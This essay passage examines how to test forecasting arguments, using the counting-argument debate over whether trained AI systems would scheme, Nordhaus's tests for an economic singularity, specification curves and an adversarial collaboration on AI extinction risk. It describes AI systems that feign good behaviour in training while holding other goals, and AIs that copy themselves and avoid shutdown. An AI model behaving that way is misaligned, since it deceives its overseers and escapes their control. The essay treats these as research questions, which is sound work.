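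In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) applied the same reasoning to a question with a known answer, whether neural networks can generalize to problems that were not in their training data. Suppose a network must answer ten yes-or-no questions and its training covers six. There are 16 (2⁴) ways to answer the other four, and only one gets them all right. Counting therefore suggests that the network will almost certainly make mistakes.

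One real example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of possible ways to answer the remaining problems has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of them get most answers wrong. Yet networks trained like this do solve new problems. In another experiment, ordinary training produced a network that was right on 98.5 percent of new examples, while similar networks that researchers deliberately built to do badly fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 percent on new examples, little better than guessing. Training evidently favors some networks strongly, but we can't tell which by counting the possibilities.

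Defenders of the counting argument reply that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. They argue that many different programs can behave identically, and that when the behavior is simple, more of the program can vary without changing it. Steven Byrnes, the critic of economics courses, made this case in a reply to a later review of the essay, building on an argument by the AI researcher Evan Hubinger.

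The ten questions can illustrate the reply. Suppose a program is a string of 20 binary digits. The correct rule takes up 5 of these digits and leaves 15 free, so 2¹⁵, or 32,768, programs follow the rule. Each of the 15 wrong patterns of answers takes up 15 digits and leaves 5 free, so 15 × 2⁵, or 480, programs produce a wrong pattern. Counted this way, 98.6 percent of the programs that fit the training data generalize correctly, so the amended argument passes the test that the original failed.

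Byrnes thinks the amended argument still points to scheming, because a capable enough AI would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was. On this view, training couldn't remove the wrong goals, and a program with an arbitrary goal is simpler than one that specifies helpfulness. Another reviewer, who had reluctantly given the essay a 9, cut the score to 1 because of Byrnes's comment, but still wondered what counting adds once simplicity determines the weights. The reviewer also described an AI that learned to go right in a video game, instead of seeking the coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this, even though countless other wrong rules would also have fitted those levels.

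Byrnes answers that his argument assumes an AI that can plan and deceive, and that this one was far too weak to scheme. The distinction is fair, but it is also the easiest way to evade a known-case test. If we set aside the argument's failures on weak systems, we must also set aside its successes on them, which leaves it little support beyond its own logic.

Belrose and Pope also claim more than their arguments support. They put the chance of scheming arising on its own at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. But refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is rare, and they only sketch their separate evidence that it is, such as the tendency of networks to respond smoothly to small changes in their inputs.

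The dispute resumed in May 2026 with *Counting arguments in AI safety*, which uses Bertrand's paradox. In this puzzle, a random line is drawn across a circle, and the problem is to find the probability that the part inside the circle is longer than a side of the largest equilateral triangle that fits there. The answer is 1/3 if the line passes through two random points on the edge, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is chosen at random along a radius, and 1/4 if the midpoint of the part inside the circle is chosen at random. "Random" has no single meaning until someone specifies how the line is drawn. Yudkowsky's estimate of how long an intelligence explosion would last had the same weakness.

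One commenter answered that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of the total under almost any way of counting. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and added that most DNA that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would give it no legs, but evolution made legs common anyway. By the end, the author accepted that counting provides some evidence, and the commenter accepted that nearly all the work is in finding out how training changes the odds.

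The same kind of test applies to economists' arguments. Some economists in the 2026 survey doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. The same reasoning in 1700 would have ruled out modern growth, because no country had yet raised income per person by 2 percent a year for a century. But it would have been right in nearly every earlier century. A test covering every century would be fairer, because a critic who mentions only 1700 has chosen the known case for its result, just as a forecaster might choose a model for its conclusion.

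### Name the observations in advance

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, listed what economic data should look like if better computers were about to push growth past 20 percent a year, his threshold for explosive growth. In his model, people produce output using labour and information capital, such as computers and software. Growth keeps accelerating if the elasticity of substitution between the two is above one, but better computers eventually stop adding to growth if it is below one. With an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital improving by 10 percent a year, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years.

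He derived six tests from this model and a seventh from consumer spending, then applied them to US data that mostly ended in 2012 or 2013.

| What he measured | Sign of a coming singularity | What the data showed | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers' spending | Shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | Shifted slightly away from them | No |
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Averaged 1.3 percent a year and drifted down | No |
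| Capital's share of income | Rises | Rose by almost half a point a year after 2000 | Yes |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls ever faster | Fell by 1.5 percent a year in the 1990s, then by 0.5 percent | No |
| Capital per unit of output | Rises rapidly | Fell slowly | No |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100 percent | Rose, but remained small | Yes |
| Wage growth | Speeds up | Slowed from 2.0 percent a year in the 1990s to 1.1 percent | No |

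For the two tests that the economy passed, Nordhaus extended the trends and found that a singularity was about a century or more away, so he concluded that it was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post about the version he published in 2021, gives his conclusion as not before 2100.

The score of five to two is less decisive than it looks, because the two tests the economy passed, capital's share and information capital's share, are the ones Nordhaus thought were perhaps the most useful. His reason was that they depend least on how statisticians adjust prices for quality.

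Newer figures give mixed results on these two tests. Nordhaus's trend for capital's share reaches 80 percent in 2100 and implies about 45 percent for 2026. Economists in the 2026 survey started from a labour share of 55 percent, which leaves 45 percent for capital. The trend therefore seems to have continued, although the two measures may not match exactly. However, Jones and Tonetti found that the share of US business income going to computers has fallen since 2000, which suggests that computers are still a poor substitute for everything else.

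The tests would also be slow to detect a real singularity. In one of Nordhaus's examples, computers make up 2 percent of consumption, their productivity grows by 10 percent a year while that of other goods stays constant, and consumers substitute easily between them. After ten years, the computer share is 2.6 percent and growth has risen by only 0.06 percentage points. In this example, growth takes about 76 years to rise by one percentage point. Annual growth often varies by more than that for other reasons, so an economist could miss the acceleration for decades.

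Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model* that the data moved in the opposite direction from the production model's prediction in four of its six tests. This is good evidence against a model in which computers already substitute easily for labour, but poor evidence against a sudden change later. In Hanson's own 1998 model, growth and income shares are steady until machine workers become cheap enough, so an economy that followed it would have failed most of Nordhaus's tests the year before growth jumped tenfold.

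A forecaster whose model fails can blame the data. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that official statistics missed an explosion of productivity coming out of Silicon Valley. Nordhaus replied that businesses bought 77 percent of information technology, and that any gains there would show up in what those businesses produced. Consumers' purchases of information technology were only about 2.5 percent of GDP. He calculated that understating productivity growth in those products by 10 points a year would understate total growth by 0.025 points. The correct figure is 2.5 percent of 10 points, or 0.25 points, ten times his. An error of that size is still far too small to hide explosive growth, but it could turn the slight slowdown he found since 1990 into a slight speed-up.

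Forecasters can also choose their tests after looking at the data. Nordhaus published his tests and results together, so readers can't tell whether he chose the tests before seeing the results. His list is more useful for future testing, because anyone can repeat the same tests with new data, and a forecaster who wants to drop one will have to explain why. He hoped people would use it to keep a "running scoreboard".

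### Report every defensible model

Even a researcher who has named the right observations must choose how to analyse them. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) call such choices "simultaneously defensible, arbitrary, and motivated". A textbook chapter, *Specification curve analysis*, gives the example of a study that related women's finger lengths to whether they had been called tomboys as children. The researchers had measured both hands, and their hypothesis did not require them to use the right hand, the left hand or the average. A researcher who tried all three could have reported only the most striking result.

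The remedy is to run them all. A specification is one complete set of choices, and the method has three steps:

1. List every specification that makes sense in theory, is statistically valid and doesn't merely duplicate another.
2. Run them all and plot the results from smallest to largest, marking which choices produced each one. This plot is the specification curve.
3. Test the whole curve at once. Researchers can, for instance, shuffle the data at random many times to break any real link, then see how often chance alone produces a curve as extreme as the real one.

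In *Specification curve analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) applied the method to three findings from two published papers, one on whether employers discriminate against applicants with distinctively Black names and one on whether hurricanes with female names do more harm. One finding was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

Growth forecasters could do the same. In Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, growth eventually explodes if Φ is above one. Their result depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, and on the automation rate, x. The table uses three values of σ from the range of published estimates and three values of x: the rate for private business, half that rate (in case ChatGPT overestimated past automation), and the rate for the computer industry.

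| | x = 0.85% | x = 1.7% | x = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 2.07 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.30 | 2.83 |
| σ = 0.7 | 1.11 | 2.06 | 4.61 |

Φ is above one in six of the nine specifications. The full table shows that growth settles down only if σ is low or automation is slow. Someone who saw only the result for business at σ = 0.3 would conclude that growth settles down without knowing about these conditions. A proper analysis would also refit the rest of the model for each combination and drop those that couldn't reproduce past growth.

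Deciding which specifications are defensible is difficult. Jones and Tonetti argue that the true σ is lower than the published estimates, which is a reason to drop the bottom row. Growth then explodes in three cases out of six. Someone who also considers the computer industry unrepresentative can drop the last column, and growth explodes in one case out of four. Someone who keeps every σ but sees no reason to halve ChatGPT's estimates can drop the first column instead, and growth explodes in five cases out of six. Each exclusion has a respectable reason, but the share of cases in which growth explodes ranges from 25 percent to 83 percent depending on which exclusions are made.

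A forecaster can also pad the list by adding σ = 0.65 and σ = 0.75, which would make explosive growth look more common without adding any evidence. The ban on duplicates should prevent this, but someone has to judge what counts as a duplicate. Reading "six out of nine" as a 67 percent chance of explosive growth is also a mistake, because it treats every specification as equally likely. Belrose and Pope found the same error in the counting argument.

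Researchers can at least argue in public about which specifications are reasonable. In the supplement to their 2020 paper, Simonsohn and colleagues give nine pages to the reasonable specifications for the hurricane study alone. Researchers could go further by asking critics to propose specifications before anyone runs them. Studies in which many teams analyse the same data do something similar, since no single person chooses all the specifications.

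A specification curve can't include models that nobody thought of. All nine numbers in the table come from one formula, so they would all be wrong if research didn't feed back into automation in the way Jones and Tonetti assume.

### Design the test with opponents

In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views agree on a test in advance. Each side can object to a test that favors the other, so neither controls which test is used.

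In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the typical sceptic worked for 80 hours and the typical concerned participant for 31.

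They looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's forecasts the most. For example, a concerned participant might put the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent and give some event a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happened, she would lower the risk to 6.2 percent, and if it didn't, she would raise it to 29.7 percent. These forecasts are consistent because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. By the researchers' measure, such a question is 5 to 10 percent as informative as learning whether AI will cause a catastrophe. At least half of each group had a question at least that informative.

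Forecasts changed little, with the median rising from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among sceptics and falling from 25 to 20 percent among concerned participants. The sceptics' arguments accounted for little of that drop. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4.

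One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 points to 21.5. The near-term economic effects of AI, which economists and AI researchers often debate, were not a strong crux for either the sceptics or the concerned participants.

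#### What explained the gap

The project gave moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides had misunderstood each other, since each could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the years to 2030 explained little of their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also reports that both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned.

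They disagreed much more about what would follow, and much of that disagreement was about how soon it would happen. The median concerned participant expected that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. But the groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40 percent for the concerned and 30 percent for the sceptics.

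This reflected different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted arguments with many logical steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven others extinct. Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed in a similar way in 2008, about which past events to use as precedents and how far to trust a chain of reasoning. Eight weeks of organized discussion barely changed the participants' disagreement on these questions.

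Track records don't yet favor either superforecasters or experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk* examined an earlier tournament that included both groups. On 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, they were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress.

#### How opponents can avoid a real test

Opponents may agree on a test because neither side has much to lose from it. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on one such project in consciousness research, warns that a test on which every theory makes a prediction may concern only a side issue. A theory may also need extra assumptions to make a prediction, and its supporters can blame those assumptions if the prediction fails. Similarly, in the AI project, the concerned group's best questions were mostly about research on making AI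 safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI seeking power in harmful ways, so a question that suited both groups was unlikely to be the most important one for either.

The organizers also choose who represents each side, which can determine the result. People who already respect their opponents may converge, but committed advocates probably won't.

Changing people's minds may be too strict a measure of success for adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34 percent reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory worked and when their opponent's did. For forecasters, that could be more useful than a compromise between forecasts of 0.12 and 20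 percent, which neither side would have any reason to believe.

### Fair choices and correct models

A forecaster who chooses a model completely impartially, for example by drawing lots among curves that fit the data equally well, can still be wrong.

Reporting every defensible model and working with opponents mainly limit what a forecaster can choose or hide. These procedures show how much a conclusion depends on particular assumptions, which is a good reason to trust it less or more, but they add no new facts about the economy or AI. Testing a model against known cases and observations named in advance does add facts, so it can show that the model is wrong, as the addition problems did for the simplest version of the counting argument.

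Passing such a test supports a model only if its rivals would probably have failed it. We would expect most of Nordhaus's results both if growth stayed steady forever and under Hanson's 1998 model before machine workers arrived. Those results therefore don't help us choose between the two, however fairly Nordhaus picked his tests.
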